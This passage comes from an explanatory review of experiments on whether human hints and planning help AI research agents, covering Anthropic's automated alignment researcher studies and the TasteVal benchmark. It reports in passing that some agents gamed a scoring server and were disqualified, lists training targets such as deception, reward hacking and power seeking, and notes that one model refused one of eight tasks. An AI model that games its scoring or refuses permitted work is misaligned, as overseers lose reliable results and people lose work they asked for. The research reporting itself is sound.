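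All of these tests with hints used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models would probably follow a published method much more reliably, given how well Claude Fable 5 did on the speedrun's optimizer track without outside ideas. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell with hints, but a current model's score might rise, or change little if the model already finds methods as good as the published ones.

### Hints chosen with hindsight

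A published method is usually better than the advice an expert could have given before the research began. Its authors may have tried several approaches and written up the one that worked. An agent given that method avoids their failed attempts, which the paper may not mention.

The benchmarks select further among published papers. Wu and colleagues kept papers whose results they could reproduce and whose methods could bring a significant improvement within two days. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers that major conferences had already singled out, narrowed them to 90 with a language model's help, and then picked five. In the competitions that Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues used, the entrants who did badly were often experts too, so a hint from one of those entries would be a fairer example of what a knowledgeable adviser might suggest beforehand.

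Suppose an expert considers five methods for a task that look equally promising. One turns out to be worth 80 points and the other four 20 each, so a method picked at random is worth 32 on average. An agent's own plan is worth 40, and the agent builds any plan correctly 60% of the time.

| Plan | Average worth | Agent's average score | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 40 | 24 | |
| The expert's pick, before any experiments | 32 | 19.2 | −4.8 |
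| The method that worked, after publication | 80 | 48 | +24 |

Even if giving an agent the published method as a hint doubled its score in an experiment, a laboratory that then assigned an expert to advise its agents might see their scores fall slightly. Much of the hint's value came from the experiments that had shown which of the five methods was best, and an expert advising on a new problem doesn't have those results yet.

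Giving an agent a method that is already known to work is ideal for measuring implementation. However, it overstates how much a human adviser would help on an unsolved problem, because the adviser would not have the benefit of hindsight.

Hindsight therefore weakens the evidence from a large rise more than the evidence from a small rise or a fall. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 13.88 points when given methods that score about 80, and GPT-4o closed 3.5% of the gap when given ideas from leading papers and top competitors. Both agents did badly even though the hints were better than most advice.

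A published method can be a worse hint than an expert's advice. Researchers choose methods that give good results and may have months to make them work, so they have no reason to prefer one that an agent can build in a day. An adviser who knew the agent's weaknesses could suggest a less powerful but much easier method, as the agents often chose for themselves. The drops in performance in InnovatorBench and on the rainfall task show what can happen when an agent receives an ambitious method, but they may not apply to advice that accounts for the agent's abilities.

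The tasks in *RExBench* avoid part of the hindsight problem. An agent succeeds if it reproduces the expert's numbers, whether or not the new idea improved anything, so the experts didn't need to choose ideas that worked. The hints still benefit from hindsight about the code, because Edwards and colleagues wrote them from finished solutions.

Researchers could measure what an adviser can contribute in advance by asking several experts for plans before anyone has solved the task and testing every plan, including those that turn out badly. They could also give the agent the published method in a separate arm. The difference between the agent's scores with the expert plans and with the published method would show how much of the published method's benefit comes from knowing which idea worked.

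## Choosing the starting direction for automated alignment researchers

An adviser on an unsolved problem has to make suggestions before anyone knows what works. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 tested such advice in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Both used teams of Claude agents, which Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers (AARs), to propose training methods, run the experiments and refine the results. In the first study, a team whose members each started from a different loose direction did much better than a team without directions. In the second, ideas from experienced human researchers made no clear difference.

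### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work out how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. People may face the same problem when they supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In the main task, a model reads two chatbot replies and predicts which one people preferred. A model with about 0.5 billion parameters labels the training examples, making some mistakes, and the agents look for the best way to train a model with 4 billion parameters. The agents never see the correct labels.

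Their score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the gap-closed measure written as a fraction. The baseline is the weak teacher's accuracy, and the reference is the accuracy the strong model (the student) reaches when it learns from correct labels.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The researchers then ran two teams of nine agents. Each agent in the directed team received a different suggestion, while the undirected team received none. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says one suggestion was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and another was to think about giving some training examples more weight than others. Agents in each team worked separately but shared their findings and code.

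The directed team improved much faster and reached 0.97 after five days, or 800 hours of agent time. Anthropic describes the undirected team's result as almost triple the human baseline, which means just under 0.69. The directions therefore added about 0.3, but the agents did far better than the two researchers even without them.

These directions left nearly all of the planning to the agents. One method the agents developed searches for a pattern of activity inside the strong model that separates true answers from false ones. It trains the model mostly on examples where that pattern agrees with the teacher's label, then makes small random changes to the model and keeps those that make its predictions more confident and less dependent on the order of the two replies. This method reached 0.93. A direction such as "use interpretability tools" would have specified very little of it.

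The researchers assigned the directions, but the directions contained little expertise. Reweighting data, for example, is a standard technique, and Claude could probably have listed nine such starting points. No team in the main experiment was given directions written by Claude, so the gain may come from giving the agents different starting points, regardless of who wrote them.

Each arm also had only one team. The nine agents in a team are not independent runs, because one agent's lucky discovery spreads to the others through the shared code. A difference of 0.3 is large, but without a second team in either arm, nobody knows how much two teams with the same setup would differ. Anthropic disqualified entries that gamed the scoring, but agents could submit unlimited predictions to the scoring server, so some of each team's score probably came from selecting methods that happened to do well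 on that test set.

### Why agents without directions converge

Wen and colleagues explain the difference by what they call entropy collapse: undirected agents soon work on the same few ideas. They had Claude sort every proposed idea into one of 11 families, such as filtering the training data, combining several models, or self-training, in which the student learns from its own predictions. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use across the team at each moment:

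H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. If nine agents work in nine different families, the entropy is 3.2 bits. If six work on self-training and the other three each work in a different family, it is 1.4 bits, and if all nine work on self-training, it is zero. The entropy fell quickly in the undirected team as agents concentrated on self-training and a few other approaches, while the directed team stayed spread out.

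Suppose each family has a 20% chance of containing an excellent method, independently of the others, and an agent that works in the right family always finds it. If all nine agents choose the same family, the team succeeds 20% of the time. If they choose nine different families, it succeeds 87% of the time. This improvement comes entirely from spreading the agents across families, since their planning and programming skills are the same in both cases.

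The researchers' judgement would have been a poor way to choose that one direction, because they report that agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. Sending all nine agents towards the approach an expert thought most promising might therefore have done more harm than good. Wen and colleagues even doubt whether this problem requires research taste, in the sense of choosing directions that turn out well, because trying enough different directions may substitute for it.

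Other researchers have also seen groups of models converge, and *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) attributes some of this to how the models interact, which can make them agree too early. But agents also learn from each other, so keeping them apart may not be a good remedy. In a later Anthropic experiment on one problem, agents that could read each other's results closed 23.3% of the gap, while agents that could not closed 17.1%, although each figure comes from a single run. Giving agents different starting directions lets them share results with less risk that they all begin in the same place.

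### Loose directions and specific ideas

During development, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas for the agents to carry out. The agents made much less progress with these than with loose directions, partly because many of the ideas were again about self-training. Generating more ideas and having models check and debate them only reduced this problem. Many ideas that sounded principled also did not work. An agent with a loose direction could change course after a bad early result, but an agent committed to a specific idea kept using computing time on it.

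The directions and the ideas in this comparison differ in both detail and source, but it does show that a more detailed hint is not always better. A loose direction also avoids a problem seen in the tests with published methods, where Claude Sonnet 4 often failed to build what the hint described. An agent told to think about reweighting the data can choose a version it can code. In the V × q model, a loose direction can lead to a more valuable plan without reducing the chance of building it.

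Fixed workflows did badly too. The researchers had the agents propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a quick test, run the full training and analyse the results, in that order. This forced an agent into a full training run even when a small experiment could have checked the assumption behind its idea. Without the workflow, agents often ran the small experiment first.

Another alternative was an evolutionary search, which keeps and modifies earlier ideas according to their scores. It can maintain diversity by favouring approaches that few agents have tried, but it does not account for why an idea scored low. If training fails because the updates to the model are too large, the search may drop the whole approach, whereas an agent that reads the logs can correct the setting and try again. Diversity alone was therefore not enough in these trials, because the agents also had to judge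 whether a failure came from the idea or its implementation.

Wen and colleagues describe these findings as consistent patterns across many development runs, but they did not test them at full scale.

### Thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested specific ideas from people, using teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each team tried to correct one fault in a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. One fault was deception, in which a model under pressure contradicts its own earlier answers. Another was jailbreaks, in which it complies with a harmful request because someone has disguised it. A team worked for up to 48 hours, or until it stopped improving, and usually tried at least 150 methods. Each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics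 processor.

The score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closes. The researchers calculate this share on three to five tests and take the geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests scores 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero. The researchers also reject a method if it clearly damages the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

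The hints came from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average). Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults in the study. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. They could use AI tools to find papers and write, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each submission.

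Chen and colleagues call these ideas research directions, but they are closer to plans. The submission form covered the training objective, the data sources and the procedure for generating data. The published example, for deception, also specifies the number of examples (about 1,000), which parts of the network to train and the starting learning rate.

Each of the 30 ideas went to all five agents in a fresh team. Their instructions were to implement the idea faithfully, filling in any missing details, measure it, and then improve it. After that, they were free to bring in other ideas, and could abandon the original if something else clearly worked better after a fair trial. Another 30 teams worked on the same seven faults and chose their own direction.

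The two groups reached similar scores. The number of pairs varied by fault, with seven teams per arm working on jailbreaks, six on deception and only one on power seeking. The main comparison pools all 30 pairs, although the best scores range from 26% on one fault to 96% on another. The published intervals around the pooled averages therefore include a lot of variation unrelated to the hint, and the comparison could easily miss a benefit or harm of several points.

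A further test on jailbreaks gave some teams several human ideas at once. The researchers ran seven teams with no human idea, seven whose agents all shared one, and seven whose agents each received a different one, drawn at random from the seven that people had proposed for this fault. The teams without human ideas finished highest, but the differences were well within the uncertainty. The three average curves stayed close together from start to finish, so the ideas did not save noticeable time either.

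### What the researchers' ideas scored by themselves

It helps to know how good these expert plans were before concluding that agents don't benefit from such plans. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea, trained the model with it three times and applied the same tests. Their results below compare the best human idea on each fault, scored before the check for damage to general abilities, with the agents' best method in the main run.

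| Fault | Human ideas | Best human idea | Agents' best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 68% | 82% |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23% | 41% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 3 | 15% | 79% |
| Sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion) | 4 | 12% | 26% |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 5 | 0% | 96% |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% |

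The idea for power seeking then failed the check, so three of the seven faults had no human idea that counted as an improvement. On average, the agents outperformed the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had to submit an idea without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from each attempt and their figure is the best of roughly 150. The researcher who wrote the deception plan described its settings as starting values to tune, but had no chance to tune them. The geometric mean also makes first attempts look especially bad, because an idea that works on two tests and slightly worsens a third scores zero. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas 20%, but the 85% averages each run's best method, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. Chen and colleagues do not treat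 their results as a direct comparison between people and agents.

Even so, the scores affect how to interpret the hint experiment. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap, while a team working alone in the main run closed 67%. A plan that starts so far behind may help little, however well the agents implement it. It could still contain a good approach that needs tuning, but the agents had a day or two to tune it and did not end up ahead.

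The human ideas also resembled what the agents would have tried anyway. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both record what the model answers without pressure, then train it to give the same answer under pressure. The human plan adds a focus on questions where the model changes its answer under pressure, while the agents' method adds pairs of true and false statements so that the model doesn't learn to contradict everything. A hint like this can be correct and still change very little, as with the customer-service agents that received a plan matching what they already did.

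The human ideas were also no more original in general. Chen and colleagues had models rate how far each idea departed from published work and how surprising it was. On a scale from 1 to 100, the human ideas averaged 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, while the agents' winning methods scored 39 and 42. These ratings don't suggest that people supplied approaches the agents would have missed, though language models are imperfect judges of originality.

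The human ideas were costly, since eight hours of a researcher's time costs $1,200 at $150 an hour. Model usage costs about $4 an hour per agent, so running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960, not including the graphics processors. A human idea would have to improve the results a fair amount to be worth more to a laboratory than a second run.

### Hints that both groups already had

Chen and colleagues write that their comparison "does not test whether human ideas help". Before every run, with or without a researcher's idea, four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey. Each entry summarizes a method, explains why and when it should work, and gives the ordered steps and settings needed to reproduce it. So even the teams without a researcher's idea had a collection of solution sketches, nearly all of which presumably began as human research.

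The survey may have helped more than any single idea. In another experiment on sycophancy, agents without internet access closed 20.7% of the gap without the survey and 29.4% with it. Each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than these 8.7 percentage points, so the benefit is uncertain. But if the survey does help, both runs in each of the 30 pairs already had many hints, and the comparison measures the effect of adding one more.

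The comparison therefore tests whether it matters who chooses the starting point when the agents have already read the relevant research. The study's abstract concludes more broadly that current agents "may not need guidance from experienced researchers". The results support this only for agents with a literature survey and tests that give a clear score within about half an hour of training. Both groups also received some human guidance, because people chose the faults and tests.

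Allowing teams to abandon the idea keeps agents from spending two days on a method that doesn't work, but it weakens the test further. With about 150 attempts, a team has plenty of chances to recover from a bad hint or make up for not having a good one, so the final scores move closer together. Counting how many winning methods still used the researcher's idea would show whether the teams had built on the hints or discarded them.

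### Does a wider search raise the score?

The best-known evidence for diversity comes from a Meta paper, *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025). It studied about 11,000 runs, covering six language models, on MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle machine learning contests. An agent earns a medal if its entry would have ranked high enough among the human ones. For each agent, the researchers recorded which kinds of machine learning model it planned to train in its first ideas, at most five per run, and calculated the entropy of those kinds.

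Agents with more varied plans won more medals. The three stronger language models planned an average of 3.5 different kinds of model in their first five ideas, compared with 2.8 for the three weaker ones. This doesn't show that variety led to more medals, because a stronger language model probably knows more methods and also writes better code.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with DeepSeek-R1 on 22 of the contests, with ten repeats and two search methods. They showed the normal agents their earlier ideas and told them to try varied ones. They told the other agents to propose similar ideas. These agents planned at most two kinds of model on 70% of tasks, compared with 40% for the normal agents, and their medal rate was lower by 6.9 percentage points with one search method and 8.4 with the other.

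This is much better evidence than the correlation, but the change in instructions may have affected more than diversity. The normal prompt asked for a simple first idea, then two of moderate complexity and two advanced ones. The researchers removed this sequence in the low-diversity arm, which may explain some of the fall. The experiment also made agents less varied than they normally are, so it doesn't show that extra variety would help an agent that already has some.

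A wider search could also help R1 get around implementation problems. If R1 cannot get an image-processing network to run, it may still have a submission from an early idea based on decision trees. The fall in medals when R1 repeated itself therefore doesn't measure only the quality of its ideas.

Chen and colleagues found no similar connection in their own runs and conclude that the breadth of the search does not correlate with performance. They sorted methods into families and measured diversity as the entropy over a moving window of 41 methods. Averaged over ten runs, diversity stayed roughly level, declining slightly, while the score kept rising.

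A more detailed analysis in the same study gives a different impression, because teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run and, on most faults, later settled on a single approach. Chen and colleagues describe the exploratory phase as the productive part. However, early progress is usually easier in any search, diverse or not, so the timing is weak evidence either way. A proper test would compare teams that kept exploring with teams that did not, on the same fault.

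The jailbreak test with five human ideas was a step towards this. Those teams started out more varied, at 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for teams with one shared idea, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three types of team were at about 0.4 bits, out of a maximum of 3 for eight families. The short period of extra variety did not help in this experiment, but the effect of lasting variety remains untested because none of the teams stayed varied.

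In a further experiment on sycophancy and power seeking, Chen and colleagues made the agents search more widely by letting a team train only methods that another model rated as sufficiently surprising. The winning methods' originality ratings rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The team scored higher than the ordinary run on sycophancy and matched it on power seeking. In longer test conversations that the agents had not optimized for, the new method did much better than the ordinary run's on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. With one run per fault, this only suggests that agents sometimes miss good approaches because they stay close to familiar ones.

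### Explaining the disagreement

The two Anthropic studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Wen and colleagues gave each agent in a team a different direction, while in the main comparison by Chen and colleagues, all five agents in a team received the same idea. If loose directions help by keeping agents from duplicating each other's work, there is no reason to expect one shared plan to have the same benefit.

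Only the jailbreak teams with five different ideas come close to repeating the first experiment, and their agents soon converged. The set-up may have encouraged this, because after every method an agent started a fresh session and read a leaderboard of the whole team's results before choosing what to try next. The instructions also let agents leave their idea for a clearly better one. Agents in the first study shared results too, but their different directions kept their work varied for longer. An agent may find it easier to stay with a direction such as "reweight the data" than with a finished plan, because one bad result does not rule out the whole direction.

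The quality of the hints probably matters as well. The researchers' plans scored poorly before tuning and were no more original than the agents' own ideas, which is enough to explain why they did not raise the final scores. But the first team benefited from suggestions with almost no detail, and the variety of those suggestions explains this better than their quality.

Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than Claude Opus 4.6 and may choose better starting points by itself, but it still converged on similar methods within each task. On sycophancy, 98% of its methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. If the newer model does choose better, it settles on a better approach rather than considering more of them. Neither study ran both models on the same task, so the effect of the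 newer model is still a guess.

The survey could explain part of the difference in a similar way. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence in their runs to the dominant literature. Agents that read the same recipes are likely to start with the same well-known methods, and a human researcher who knows that literature is likely to suggest one of them too. Teams with and without a human idea would then start with similar methods.

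The tasks also differ in how much the agents lose by converging. In the earlier calculation, every approach had a 20% chance of working. Suppose instead that the agents' favourite approach has a 90% chance and the others still have 20%. If all nine agents choose the favourite, they succeed 90% of the time. If one agent takes the favourite and the other eight each try a different alternative, the team succeeds 98% of the time, a gain of only eight percentage points, compared with 67 before. In practice, the team would also have fewer agents left to refine the favourite.

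Weak-to-strong supervision looks more like the first case. The published methods gave a PGR of only about 0.2, and what worked surprised the researchers. The faults in the August study look more like the second case, since researchers have published many remedies for them. The choice of approach still mattered there. In a separate test on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues limited one team of agents to training the model by imitation, with any data it liked, and the team closed just 4.5% of the gap. Another team could also train the model to match the full set of probabilities that a version of itself assigns to possible next words. It closed 18.7%, and 84% of its accepted methods used this option. A team with no such restrictions closed 26.4%. With a poor approach, these agents would have lost most of their progress, but they found a good one without a researcher's help.

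Differences in the tasks and in how long the agents stay apart seem to explain the results best, but Anthropic changed the model, task, survey, team size and type of hint at once. Researchers could separate the effects of some of these changes by running Claude Opus 4.8 on weak-to-strong supervision with undirected teams, teams given loose directions by people, and teams given loose directions by Claude. If both kinds of directed team did equally well and better than the undirected teams, the benefit would come from assigning different directions, and people would not have to write them. Cost is the main obstacle. The directed team in the first study cost about $18,000, so running five teams of each kind would cost around $270,000 at that price.

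In both studies, the researchers wrote their plans once, and the agents made every later decision. The findings therefore apply only to expert help with the starting point. An expert who chose each experiment for a coding agent after seeing the last result might help much more.

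## Holding the coder fixed and changing who plans

The experiments so far kept one agent and changed the hint. Researchers can instead give every planner, human or model, the same coding agent and compare the planners' scores. Since the same agent writes all the code, differences in score should come from the plans. This design also lets experts read each result and choose the next experiment, rather than only write a plan at the start. Jaffe and Sherburn tested experts and models this way in October 2026.

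### A planner that never writes code

The TasteVal benchmark divides the work between a Researcher, which chooses experiments and interprets the results, and a Coder, which writes and runs the code. Twenty models and 24 human experts took the role of Researcher. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, and it was not told whether a person or a model was giving the instructions.

The eight tasks are secret so that no model can learn the solutions in training, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar, unused task. In it, the Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and chooses 500 million of them to train a small language model. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, but both count equally in the score. The Researcher has to decide how much of each language to use, how to filter out spam and whether to repeat the scarce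 Zulu pages.

Work on a task goes in rounds:

1. The Researcher describes an experiment in ordinary language. In the published example, it asks for an equal share of each language, no filtering, and default training settings.
2. A monitor, which is also a language model, reads the description. It rejects descriptions that dictate code and those so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions.
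3. The Coder builds exactly what the description asks for and runs it on one H100, a powerful Nvidia graphics processor. If it can't do so without changing the experiment, it reports a failure.
4. The Coder scores the result and writes a report. Another monitor rejects reports that interpret the results or suggest what to try next.
5. The Researcher reads the report, but never the code, and designs the next experiment.

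During an experiment, the Researcher can watch the training curves, cancel the run, or ask a separate model, the Liaison, about the Coder's progress. The attempt ends after 40 hours of activity on the H100 or 120 hours in total. Idle time doesn't count towards the 40 hours, so the Researcher can read and think at length between experiments. It sees its validation scores, but the final result comes from a hidden test set.

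The experts had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent four to 16 hours reviewing the literature beforehand. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the reference. With 24 experts and eight tasks, the reference is the best of about three attempts, so the models are compared with a better result than a typical expert's. A model's own result is its average over six runs per task.

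### Measuring plans in hours of computing

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much compute two planners need to reach the weaker run's final score. It is the measure of time saved described earlier, calculated at that score.

Suppose the best expert finishes at a score of 1 after 40 hours. If a model passes that score after 20 hours, its compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. When a model does worse than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the model finishes at 0.6 after 40 hours, and the expert had passed 0.6 after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The researchers combine tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

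A multiplier of 2 means the model needs half the time on the same machine. It doesn't mean the model could do as well in the same time with half as many machines, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results.

The measure stops working for models far below the experts. If the expert's first submission arrives after two hours, every model that finishes below that submission's score gets the same 2/40 = 0.05. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare old models with GPT-4 and the newest ones with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results into expert units. As a simplified example, if Opus 5.0 is 1.3 times as efficient as the experts on a task, a model twice as efficient as Opus 5.0 gets a multiplier of 2.6. The newest models' multipliers therefore depend partly on how well this conversion works, while the final score relative to the experts needs no conversion.

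### From far behind the experts to slightly ahead

This table shows some of the results. In the last column, a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert attempt scores 1.

| Planner | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
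| Best expert attempt | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 (0.24 to 1.11) | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.24) | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt. Its average run cost $282, including the Coder and the GPU, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven barely changes its result.

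The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier can vary by orders of magnitude from task to task, and there are only eight tasks. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra may be no better than the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's figure.

The three-month doubling time for the leading models' compute multiplier has a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the multiplier had doubled only about every 14 months. The slower trend in final scores shows no clear change at that point.

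The two trends can differ this much because progress usually slows towards the end of a run. If an expert spends the last 20 hours going from 0.95 to 1, a slightly better planner may pass 1 in half the time. Opus 5.5's final score is only 13% higher than Opus 4.8's, but its compute multiplier is 2.7 times as high. The multiplier is more useful to a laboratory short of computing time. For one that mostly cares about the quality of the result after 40 hours, the recent models have improved much less.

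The final scores can also be read as a kind of hint experiment in which the expert makes every planning decision. With the same Coder, replacing GPT-5 with an expert planner raises the score from 0.53 to 1, while replacing Opus 5.5 with the expert lowers it from 1.14 to 1. On these tasks, poor planning greatly held back the models of 2025, at least when a 2026 model did their coding. GPT-5's own coding may also have held it back, but TasteVal does not measure that. An expert's plans would probably help the best current models little or not at all on tasks of this kind.

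More thinking also helped, with no change to the Coder. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest effort setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the highest. In another variant, it had to write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished sooner. This multiplied its efficiency by a further 1.38, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement. In that variant, it often predicted an experiment's result and listed the conditions under which it would stop the run.

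A planner that predicts results well saves compute by skipping experiments whose outcome it can already predict. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks, given the earlier results from the same run. The baseline prediction was that the next score would equal the last one. Models have closed about half the gap between the baseline's error and a rough estimate of the error that noise in training and scoring makes unavoidable. These predictions were better than those of laboratory experiments described earlier, perhaps because the models had the results of similar experiments.

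### Where the experts still did better

The experts were better at deciding whether an improvement was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. The experts proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, and Opus 5.5 proposed about 24.

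This weakness probably hurt the models' performance only slightly here, because the researchers designed the tasks to have fast scoring with little noise. It would matter more in research with noisier results.

Neither the models nor the experts invented anything fundamental. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions. "Tuned" submissions follow an existing recipe, "composed" ones combine published parts, "modified" ones change the structure of a part, and "invented" ones contain a structural part that does not exist in the literature. No submission counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Forty hours on one graphics processor may be too little for inventions to improve results. The models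 matched the experts by choosing and combining known methods, so the result is only weak evidence about research that requires a new one.

The models also did worse without a clear score. In a variant of four tasks, the Researcher knew the general goal but not the scoring rule, and had no validation set. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts never attempted this variant, so the lower multipliers come from comparing models that lacked the scoring rule with experts who had it. Experts would presumably have done worse without it too.

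Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled the hidden data it expected. Opus 4.5 mostly held out part of its training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing what to measure is therefore another planning skill, which tasks with a visible score hardly test.

### What a fixed coder does not hold constant

Dividing the work could have lowered the models' scores, since researchers normally learn from reading their own code and logs. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by having Opus 4.8 do both jobs as a single agent. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate copy of itself. The ratio of the split setup to the single agent is 1.05, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 1.67, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. The single agent cost about half as much and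 did about three times as many training runs. It was also slightly more likely to chase random variation in the validation score.

This check shows that dividing the work did not seriously handicap Opus 4.8. It can't show that coding no longer matters, because Opus 4.8 wrote the code both times.

In the V × q model, a fixed Coder does not fix q, the chance of building a plan, because q also depends on what the planner asks for. Suppose one planner's ideas are worth 80 points but the Coder builds them only 40% of the time, while another's are worth 50 and the Coder builds them 90% of the time:

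| Planner | Average with this Coder | Average with a perfect coder |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 80 × 0.4 = 32 | 80 |
| Cautious | 50 × 0.9 = 45 | 50 |

The cautious planner wins with this Coder, though it loses with a perfect one. The win is a valid result, since a good researcher considers what the team can build, but the ranking could change as soon as a better coding model comes out.

A large effect of this kind appeared in experiments by Si and colleagues, whose automatic system turned models' ideas into code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed 50 ideas for training a small model to solve mathematics problems. When Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the code, 84% of its ideas produced a valid result, compared with 42% when GPT-5 coded the same ideas. On the speedrun task, the rates were 90% and 78%. If GPT-5 had been the fixed coder in a comparison of planners, Sonnet 4.5 would have had 21 working ideas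 on the mathematics task instead of 42, even though its planning was the same.

Opus 4.8 may likewise interpret other Claude models' descriptions more accurately than those of people or GPT models. This can't fully explain the models' high scores, because GPT-6 Astra also reached a multiplier of 1.60 with a Claude model as its Coder. Running all the planners with a second Coder from another company would show how much this effect matters.

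The experts seem to have found the division harder to work with than the models did. The monitor rejected 5.6 of their descriptions per attempt, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, and three-quarters of those rejections were for leaving out necessary details. All 24 experts asked the Liaison questions, typically 28 each, while 31% of the model runs asked none. The experts adapted, and their rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten. Rejections also didn't use any of the 40 hours. Still, the single-agent check covered only Opus 4.8, and experts who could read the code might have gained more from it.

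If a planner learns from what a coder manages to build, the coder's limits can narrow its ideas. Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, to propose better ideas by rewarding it according to each idea's result, with no reward if the code failed. On the mathematics task, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best idea in each batch did not improve. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, probably because they were more complicated, and the model learned to reason less. In the speedrun training, versions of two simple changes made up 51 of the first 128 ideas and 119 of 128 by the end: replacing one normalization step with another, and averaging the model's weights over time. The training raised q by reducing the variety of ideas, without improving the best result.

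### A coding agent that asks for ideas

Changing the planner and the coder separately shows which of them matters more. Zhang and colleagues tried two models in each role in the January 2026 study that gave ideas and coding to separate agents. They used Claude Sonnet 3.5, from 2024, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, both of which are now old.

The coding agent starts alone. When it gets stuck or sees room for improvement, it can ask the idea agent for help by stating the problem, what it has tried and what success would look like. The idea agent reads this request and the record of the work so far, including the code. It then judges whether to continue with the current approach, gives one action to take next and explains why.

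The researchers tested the agents on 51 Kaggle contests from MLE-bench, giving each run an hour and at most 50 steps. The scores below are scaled so that the worst human entry in each contest is 0 and the best is 100.

| Source of ideas | Sonnet 3.5 codes | Qwen3-8B codes |
|---|---|---|
| No idea agent | 50.6 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.2 | 25.2 |
| Sonnet 3.5 | 58.5 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 58.4 | 29.8 |

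With Sonnet 3.5 as the coding agent, replacing Qwen3-8B with Sonnet 3.5 as the idea agent raised the score by 5.3 points. With Sonnet 3.5 as the idea agent, making the same replacement for the coding agent raised it by 30.5 points. The choice of coding agent mattered more, but the 30.5-point gain partly reflects planning, because the coding agent wrote the first solution by itself and decided when to ask for help.

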